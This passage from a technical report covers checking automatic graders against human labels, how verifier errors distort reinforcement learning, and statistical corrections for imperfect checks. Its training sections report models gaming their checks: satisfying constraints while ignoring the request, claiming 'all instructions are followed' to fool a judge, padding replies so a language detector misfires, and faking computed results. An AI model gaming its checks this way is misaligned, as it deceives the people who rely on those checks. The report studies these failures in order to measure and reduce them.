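| Constraints plus a likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
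| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |

Removing the lower limit brings back very short replies, and removing the upper limit brings back longer, more predictable ones.

Across all five settings, CALIF reached a constraint score of 34.64 percent and a quality rating of 4.59. Quality stayed at about its original level, but the gain in constraint score was only 43 percent of the gain under the plain reward. On prompts that went from failing to passing, quality dropped by 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 under the plain reward. This comparison probably makes CALIF look slightly better than it is, because the extra prompts that began passing only under the plain reward may have constraints that are harder to combine with a good answer. On the three benchmarks with written criteria, CALIF beat the original model on 40 of 45 measures.

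LLM judges gave all these quality ratings, and in the training experiments the only judge was usually OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Clearly, "config" doesn't explain a function, but without human ratings it's hard to say whether users would notice the small difference between 4.51 and 4.59.

The judge also rated each reply against the request alone, without the constraints. If the user had asked for an emoji after every sentence, a judge that didn't know this might lower the rating because of the emojis. People who read the whole prompt could distinguish quality lost by obeying a constraint from quality lost by neglecting the request. They could also say whether each reply was acceptable, which would give the check's precision before and after training, a figure that an average rating can't provide.

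### Why precision can fall during training

An audit before training covers the replies that the model writes at that time. If one reply in 1,000 were empty but passed the check, a sample of 200 would contain no such replies about 82 percent of the time, and the check could appear to have perfect precision. In most of Yoon and colleagues' runs, the model writes about three million replies during training (95,373 prompts, eight replies to each and four passes through the data). Even at the original rate, around 3,000 of them would be empty replies that pass, and each one that scores above its group's average makes similar replies more likely.

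Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) model this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, using *p* for the share of replies that the check accepts and *q* for the share of accepted replies that are wrong. Precision is therefore 1 − *q*. They assume the check never rejects a correct reply, so the share of all replies that are correct is *p*(1 − *q*), but the reward depends only on *p*. If *p* rises from 50 to 90 percent while precision falls from 90 to 40 percent, the reward nearly doubles, but the share of correct replies falls from 45 to 36 percent.

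In general, correctness falls while the reward rises whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is what the model loses as wrong replies become a larger share of the accepted ones, and the right side is what it gains from having more replies accepted. The process can reinforce itself, because wrong replies contribute to the next training update in proportion to how common they already are.

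Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint, a wrong answer that ended in the right two digits, so copying it always passed. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the replies, but only 2.2 percent were correct. This shows how far precision can fall but not how far it usually falls, because the researchers had designed the shortcut and shown the model examples of it beforehand.

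They also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from the training records alone. The program accepts the same replies whether they are right or wrong, so the rewards, the updates and every curve a developer might plot are identical in both cases. Detecting the errors requires outside information about which replies are correct. When the researchers supplied this information for a quarter of the accepted replies and used it to adjust the training, 95.2 percent of the replies were correct.

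### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Many checker mistakes do little harm in training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the damage depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger the error than on how often the checker is wrong.

If the errors are random, a good reply still has a higher chance of passing than a bad one. The difference between the two chances is called J:

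J = recall + specificity − 1

The invented check at the start of this report has a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, so its J is 0.6. The theory predicts that the model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the verdicts on 40 percent of the mathematics questions used in training. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02 percent on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.85 percent without the flips. Other models are less robust, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30 percent of the verdicts.

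Exploitable errors have very different effects. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately put errors into an otherwise perfect checker. In some runs, the checker also passed any reply containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with the perfect checker ended up solving 85.6 percent of the problems. The figure was 64.3 percent when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6 percent when it was "python".

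When rewarded for using the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result, because that was how the word normally appeared in its replies, though it could have added the word to a correct solution. "Certainly" usually opened a normal worked solution, so rewarding it did less damage. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the model used the rewarded phrase before training and on whether replies containing it were better or worse than average.

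The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the models did after training. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. The researchers then made it accept errors in only one direction, which roughly halved the range of wrong answers it passed. The models ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed them consistently in that direction.

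Wrongful rejections usually did less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the checker used langdetect to reject every reply in English, including correct ones. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese. Olmo 3 kept using English but inserted repetitive words that caused langdetect to misidentify the language. Both models then learned the arithmetic. Olmo 3 found a way past the detector without being shown one, whereas in the Pangolin experiment only the model that had read about the chatbot found the bonus for German.

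A constraint check is easy to exploit in this sense because the model controls every word of its reply, and leaving out the explanation often makes the constraint easier to satisfy. But the survey's evidence comes mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Little is known yet about how quickly precision falls for a particular constraint, such as a comma ban.

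### Rewarding the answer as well

Most of the other remedies add a term to the reward that depends on the reply's content. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. If a reply passed at least some of its constraints, it gained 1 point when the reward model's score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 when it wasn't. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.3 to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. But the IFBench score dropped from 44.6 to 30, erasing most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints.

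In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether each reply fulfilled the intent of the request. A reply earned the reward only if it passed this check and all the constraint checks. They measured hacking separately with "trip wires", prompts that invite a known shortcut. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a program looks for replies that copy "<<title>>" literally.

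The intent check cut the rate of hacking on these prompts from 14.53 to 7.60 percent. In a run that used only constraint programs, the rate peaked at 65.74 percent. A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0 percent on IFEval, while the team's best model trained with it scored 87.43 percent, so someone choosing by IFEval score would have picked the model that hacked more. The trip wires catch only the kinds of shortcut their designers thought of, and "config" would probably get past them.

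A language model can also grade the constraints that programs can't. *VerIF* (2025) uses code for countable constraints and an LLM for the others, and found this combination more accurate than either method alone. The reward can then cover more kinds of constraints, but the model being trained could still satisfy them all without doing what the user asked, unless one of the criteria covers the request itself.

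Adding a judge gives the model something new to exploit. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained models against written criteria, replies began to include claims such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge accepted them. The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria to catch such tricks. They report that these changes solved the problem.

A better judge doesn't help if the criteria omit something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the criteria but preferred the original model when they judged the replies as a whole. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether the reply contains something.

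Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with rewards from two LLM judges, the original version of the model being trained and a larger Qwen3 model. For Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, the larger judge produced higher-rated answers (5.32 versus 4.95 for CALIF) but a slightly lower constraint score (41.00 versus 43.33 percent). The quality comparison favors the judge, because its reward and the final rating used the same instructions. For Tülu 3 8B, CALIF beat both judges on 10 of 11 measures. CALIF also takes less compute, since it needs no separate judge and adds at most one calculation per reply with a model that training already keeps in memory.

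Developers can also penalize the model for drifting too far from its original behavior, a standard technique called KL regularization. The penalty limits the damage by restricting how much training can change the model. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to keep Qwen3-1.7B's quality at 3.98, the model's constraint score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00 percent.

When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth training step, the runs that had stalled largely recovered. The runs that had collapsed needed the perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the rewarded phrase. No perfect checker exists for open-ended requests, so people would have to provide the accurate verdicts.

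Guo, Liang and colleagues kept their trip wires out of the reward because a model can learn to satisfy any measure it is trained on. The same applies to a judge, so a developer who puts one in the reward needs a different judge, or human readers, to find out whether the answers have improved.

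## How to validate a surface check against human judgements

Nobody can tell from a surface check's code how often it will be wrong about real outputs. To find out, people have to read a sample of those outputs and compare their verdicts with the check's. Suppose a researcher tells two chatbots to find out what people like before recommending a book, and grades the replies with `last_sentence`, the rule that passes a reply whose last sentence ends in a question mark. An audit of that rule could go like this:

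1. Write down the target property and decide the borderline cases in advance. Here, a reply passes if it tries to find out what the user likes. "I wonder if you'd prefer a novel" counts, but an offer to suggest something shorter doesn't. The definition should also say whether the rest of the reply matters, and whether the raters see formatted text or the raw characters.
2. Take replies from both chatbots, and from every version of the prompt.
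3. For each chatbot, draw one random sample from the replies that passed the check and another from those that failed, and record how many there were of each.
4. Shuffle the replies, hide the check's verdict and the chatbot's name, and have two people label every reply independently. A rater who knows that the check passed a reply may look for reasons to agree.
5. Measure how often the two raters agree, then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Keep the original labels.
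6. Report the full two-by-two table for each chatbot.
7. Fix the check if necessary, and test it on replies that nobody looked at while fixing it.

Researchers often fail to test a revised check on new replies. In the Alexa audit, all 12 questions that the question-mark test missed used the phrase "I wonder". Adding that phrase to the rule would raise its recall on those 200 replies to 100 percent, but the rule could still miss several other phrasings in the next 200. The simplest precaution is to set aside half of the labeled replies before anyone looks at the errors.

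### Sampling passes and fails separately

If a check passes 92 percent of 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 16 fails, too few to show how often the fails are wrong. Drawing 100 passes and 100 fails solves this, but the fails are then heavily overrepresented. Suppose the raters find these errors:

| | Reader passes | Reader fails | Labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | 98 | 2 | 100 of 9,200 |
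| **Check fails** | 20 | 80 | 100 of 800 |

Each labeled pass stands for 92 outputs and each labeled fail for 8. Multiplying the rows by these weights gives an estimate for all 10,000:

| | Reader passes | Reader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | 9,016 | 184 | 9,200 |
| **Check fails** | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| **Total** | 9,176 | 824 | 10,000 |

Without the weights, recall appears to be 83 percent (98 out of 118) and specificity 98 percent (80 out of 82). With them, recall is 98 percent and specificity 78 percent, so the unweighted table makes the check look weaker on recall than on specificity when it is stronger.

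The specificity estimate is imprecise because it depends on only two wrong passes, each counted 92 times. If the raters had found four wrong passes, specificity would be 63 percent. Someone who mainly wants to know the specificity should label more of the passes.

### Why 95 percent agreement can mean very little

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two sets of labels with the agreement that chance would produce:

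κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and the chance agreement pₑ is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. In the invented sample at the start of this report, the check passed 60 percent of the outputs, the reader passed 50 percent, and they agreed on 80 percent. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

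Now suppose a model is so good that the reader passes 190 of its 200 outputs:

| | Reader passes | Reader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | 188 | 8 | 196 |
| **Check fails** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The check agrees with the reader 95 percent of the time but catches only 2 of the 10 bad outputs. A program that passed everything would also agree with the reader 95 percent of the time. The check's kappa is only 0.26, because its chance agreement is 93.2 percent, and the kappa of the program that passed everything would be zero.

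Kappa also changes with the share of good outputs. A check with 95 percent recall and specificity has a kappa of 0.90 when half of the outputs are good, but 0.63 when 95 percent are. Kappa is useful for summarizing how well two raters agree on the same sample, but recall and specificity are more informative about the check.

### How much a small audit can show

Bonás and colleagues found no false positives among the 53 passes they audited for their Portuguese benchmark. If a share *e* of all passes were wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

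e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Outputs read without finding an error | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 31 | 9.2% |
| 53 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answers. If 5.5 percent of the passes in the Portuguese benchmark were wrong, scores around 92 percent would be about 5 points too high.

The first two rows apply to the 18 programs that matched every human label in the audit by Anand and Chattaraj, who labeled 15 to 31 replies for each program. This is encouraging, but a program that was wrong about one reply in ten would still have a one in five chance of matching all 15 labels in a sample of 15 replies.

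When an audit does find errors, Wilson's interval gives a range for the true rate. For an observed share *p* of *n* outputs, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the Alexa audit, the question-mark test found 80 of 92 questions, so its recall was 0.87. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.79 to 0.92, so the test might miss as many as one question in five or as few as one in twelve. Halving the interval's width would have required about four times as many labels.

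These formulas assume the outputs are independent. Ten replies to the same prompt often share a quirk, so 200 replies to 20 prompts are less informative than 200 replies to 200 prompts.

### Correcting the measured rate

Once an audit has estimated a check's recall and specificity, a researcher can use them to correct the pass rate on outputs that nobody has read. The check passes some good outputs and some bad ones:

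measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

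Suppose 60 percent of a chatbot's replies contain a question mark, and the test has a recall of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.99, as in the Alexa audit. The corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.59 / 0.86, or about 69 percent.

The errors don't always pull the score down. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above it:

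(1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity)

A check's misses and false positives cancel out at one true rate. Below that rate, the check's estimate is too high, and above it, too low. For the question-mark test, the rate is about 7 percent, so the test gives too low an estimate for nearly every chatbot that asks questions regularly. For a check with a recall of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, it is 75 percent. Such a check scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, which makes them look more alike than they are.

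The corrected figure also needs a wider margin of error, because the recall and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected rate θ as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here *p* is the measured rate on *n* outputs, *r* is the recall, *s* is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of audited outputs that the reader passed and failed. With 1,000 replies and an audit the size of the Alexa one, the corrected 69 percent has a margin of about 6.6 points either way. With a million replies, the margin would still be about 5.5 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 92 questions used to estimate the recall. Collecting more human labels would therefore reduce the margin much more than grading more replies automatically.

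The correction assumes that the check does better than chance, so that its recall and specificity add up to more than 1, and that the human labels are right. Most importantly, it assumes that the check's recall and specificity are the same on the new outputs as they were in the audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, states this last assumption explicitly. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, measured the model's recall (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) on 164 labeled pairs, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs.

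They calculated the margin of error with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on resampled data. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement, varied the recall and specificity by the amount that chance would produce in an audit of that size, and applied the correction. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the results. They drew whole papers instead of single pairs because pairs from the same paper resemble each other.

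With the error rates from that study, a measured rate of 5 percent would correspond to a true rate of only about 2 percent, and a measured rate of 2 percent would give an impossible −1.4 percent. When the property is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases even at a specificity of 97 percent. Software usually reports a negative estimate as zero, but a negative estimate means that the check can't distinguish the true rate from zero.

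A poor check may not be worth correcting. The correction divides by recall plus specificity minus 1 (J in the section on training), so a small J magnifies every error in the estimates. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected rate with the simplest alternative, which is to ignore the automatic verdicts and report the pass rate in a random sample of human-labeled outputs. If recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85 percent before the correction can give a more precise answer, no matter how many outputs the check has graded. None of the seven LLM judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

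### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, reaches the true rate another way. It starts with the check's pass rate on all the outputs and adds the average error found in the human-labeled sample:

true rate ≈ check's rate on all outputs + (human rate − check's rate) on the labeled sample

In the Alexa audit, the annotators found questions in 46 percent of the 200 replies and the question-mark test in 40.5 percent, a difference of 5.5 points. Suppose the same chatbot then wrote 10,000 replies and 42 percent of them contained a question mark. The estimate would be 47.5 percent. The table compares this with the alternatives:

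| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Question marks alone | 42.0% | ±1.0 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 46.0% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 47.7% | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 47.5% | ±3.6 points |

The question-mark count has the smallest margin but is probably about 5 points off. To get the margin in the last row from human labels alone, the researchers would have to label about 740 replies instead of 200.

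Prediction-powered inference works even if nobody knows why the check is wrong, but the labeled outputs have to be a random sample of the ones being scored. Suppose an audit of one model finds that a human reader passes 50 percent of its outputs and the check passes 60 percent, with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A better model, whose true pass rate is 80 percent, scores 78 percent on the same check. Subtracting the old 10-point error gives 68 percent, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected score. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct rate, (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 80 percent, as long as the check's recall and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

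A refined version called PPI++ decides how much weight the automatic verdicts deserve:

true rate ≈ human rate + λ × (check's rate on all outputs − check's rate on the labeled sample)

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary method. The software sets λ to minimize the variance, so if the check is nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula has no such safeguard, because with a nearly useless check it divides by a number close to zero.

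If the human labels come from the outputs being scored, the reweighted table described earlier also gives the true rate directly. In that example, the true rate was 91.8 percent and the check's rate was 92.0 percent. The Rogan-Gladen formula is mainly useful for applying error rates measured elsewhere to outputs from which nobody has labeled a sample, but it can also go badly wrong in that case.

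### When the check is harder on one model than on another

Suppose two chatbots both ask a question in 60 percent of their replies. The first nearly always uses a question mark when it asks, so the test's recall on its replies is 0.95. The second often writes "I wonder if" or "Tell me what you enjoy", and the recall is 0.75. Even with no false positives, the test gives 57 percent for the first chatbot and 45 percent for the second. With 1,000 replies from each, this 12-point difference would be highly significant in an ordinary significance test, although the chatbots ask questions equally often. The same errors can hide a real difference. If the first chatbot asked questions in only 47 percent of its replies, both would score 45 percent.

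Correcting both chatbots' scores with one shared recall widens the false difference between them. An audit that mixed their replies in equal numbers would give a recall of 0.85, and dividing by it would turn 57 and 45 percent into 67 and 53 percent, a difference of 14 points instead of 12. Auditing each chatbot separately would give the correct score, 60 percent for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much more extreme case in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark with an answer key, so Fiedler knew that Gemma was really 4.8 points better. A third model, Mistral Large, also judged the answers. Its J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is close to guessing. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead:

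| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction puts the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that makes this wrong result look certain. Using separate error rates removes the false certainty, but the interval is then too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly puts the better model ahead but overstates its lead.

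Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the two values, and the confidence interval for that difference. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. A shared correction can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

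Detecting that a check makes more errors on one model's outputs than on another's takes many labels unless the difference is large. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that recall is 0.95 for one model and 0.75 for another, a researcher needs about 50 outputs per model that human readers pass. Distinguishing 0.90 from 0.87 takes about 1,800 per model. Few teams will label that many, so a difference of a few points between models is best treated as unproven when the check's recall could plausibly vary by the same amount.

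### When the people are wrong

These calculations all treat the human labels as correct, but raters make mistakes. Suppose a check is perfect, 900 of 1,000 outputs are good, and the raters mislabel 5 percent at random. They fail 45 good outputs and pass 5 bad ones. The check fails only 95 of the 140 outputs that the raters fail, so its specificity appears to be 68 percent although it made no errors. When good outputs are common, even a low rater error rate can fail more good outputs than there are real violations.

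Two raters catch most slips of this kind, because independent mistakes seldom fall on the same output. Reviewing only the outputs where the raters disagree with the check is less sound, because every label that changes will favor the check, and mistakes that the raters and the check share will stay hidden. A fairer review also includes some of the outputs where they agreed.

People are especially unreliable at counting, so for a word limit, the raters should only decide what the user would call a word. The audit should then test whether the program counts by that definition.

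Some disagreements have no right answer because the instruction is ambiguous, as when raters have to decide whether "What do you like? Novels? History?" is one question or three. Forcing raters to choose hides the ambiguity, so the researcher can report a range instead. If 92 of 200 replies clearly pass and 12 depend on the reading, the true pass rate is between 46 and 52 percent. If most of the disagreements come from one phrase in the instruction, rewriting the instruction will help more than improving the check.

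### Using an LLM judge in place of people

An LLM judge can stand in for human raters when assessing the property requires reading the output and there are too many outputs for people to label. It makes most sense where people mostly agree, since otherwise nobody can say whether the judge is right. The judge first needs an audit that follows the same steps as the surface check's, with separate results for each model it will grade. Without that audit, comparing a surface check with the judge shows only how well two automatic methods agree.

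For their benchmark, Bonás and colleagues ran checking programs and also had GPT-4o-mini score how coherent each reply was, to catch models that satisfied the constraints with nonsense. Every model scored between 91 and 99 percent. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had compared these scores with human ratings and that the judge may not be discriminating enough. The replies may have been coherent, but a judge that approved almost everything would have produced much the same scores. Mixing in some deliberately incoherent replies would be a quick way to test whether the judge can tell the difference.

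The human labels remain useful when the judge changes, because the new judge can grade the same outputs. Fiedler points out that this isn't true when the model being graded changes, since PPI++ needs labels for the new model's outputs and a shared Rogan-Gladen correction needs evidence that the error rates still hold. Training counts as such a change, because a model can learn to exploit the check's errors.

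### A program, a model or no check at all

TellOnce, the system by Zhou and colleagues that turns users' corrections into lasting rules for an agent, has to make these decisions automatically whenever it learns a rule. A language model sends each rule down one of four routes:

| Kind of rule | Who checks it | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, unconditional and computable, such as a word limit | A program | Yes |
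| Needs interpretation | A language model | Yes |
| Clear, but no check passes validation | Nobody | Yes |
| Unclear | Nobody | No |

The programs handle only three kinds of rule: required fields in a JSON reply, a word limit, and a field that must have a fixed value. A rule such as "preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed" goes to the language model, because the agent may reword a comment as long as it keeps the reason. To judge this, the model needs to see the file before and after the edit. If the earlier version is missing, the model should answer "unknown" instead of guessing.

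Before a check goes into use, the system writes three to nine test cases, including some that follow the rule, some that break it and at least one that the rule doesn't apply to. A separate call to a language model labels these cases without seeing the intended answers and decides whether the check is faithful to the rule. The check must then give the intended verdict on every case. If it fails, the system can revise it up to three times before leaving that rule unchecked.

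Zhou and colleagues tested this procedure on 31 rules. Nineteen couldn't be judged from the available evidence, and the system correctly declined to write a check for any of them. Of the other 12, it wrote a check for 11, and 8 of those passed all their test cases. The checks gave the intended verdict on 173 of 176 test cases. The two possible verdicts were equally common, so a check that always gave the same answer would have scored 50 percent.

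In a separate test, the language model that applies the rules judged 45 of 48 pieces of work correctly. With a sample that small, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 83 to 98 percent.

This validation is good at catching a check that misstates its rule. It can't show how often the check will be wrong in use, because a language model wrote the test cases and real agents may break a rule in ways those cases don't cover. Measuring that error rate would require human labels on real outputs.

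The same concern applies to the system's main results. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, 34.7 percent of TellOnce's responses on one benchmark violated a user's preference, compared with 73.6 percent for the best competing system. But the same model, GPT-6 Luna, both checked the agent's work along the way and scored the final violations. TellOnce could therefore correct the violations that the scoring would count, while any kind that the model missed would be neither corrected nor counted. The scoring also treated responses with an "unknown" verdict as free of violations. These choices are unlikely to explain the entire difference of almost 39 points, but people would have to label a sample of responses from both systems to measure how much they contributed.
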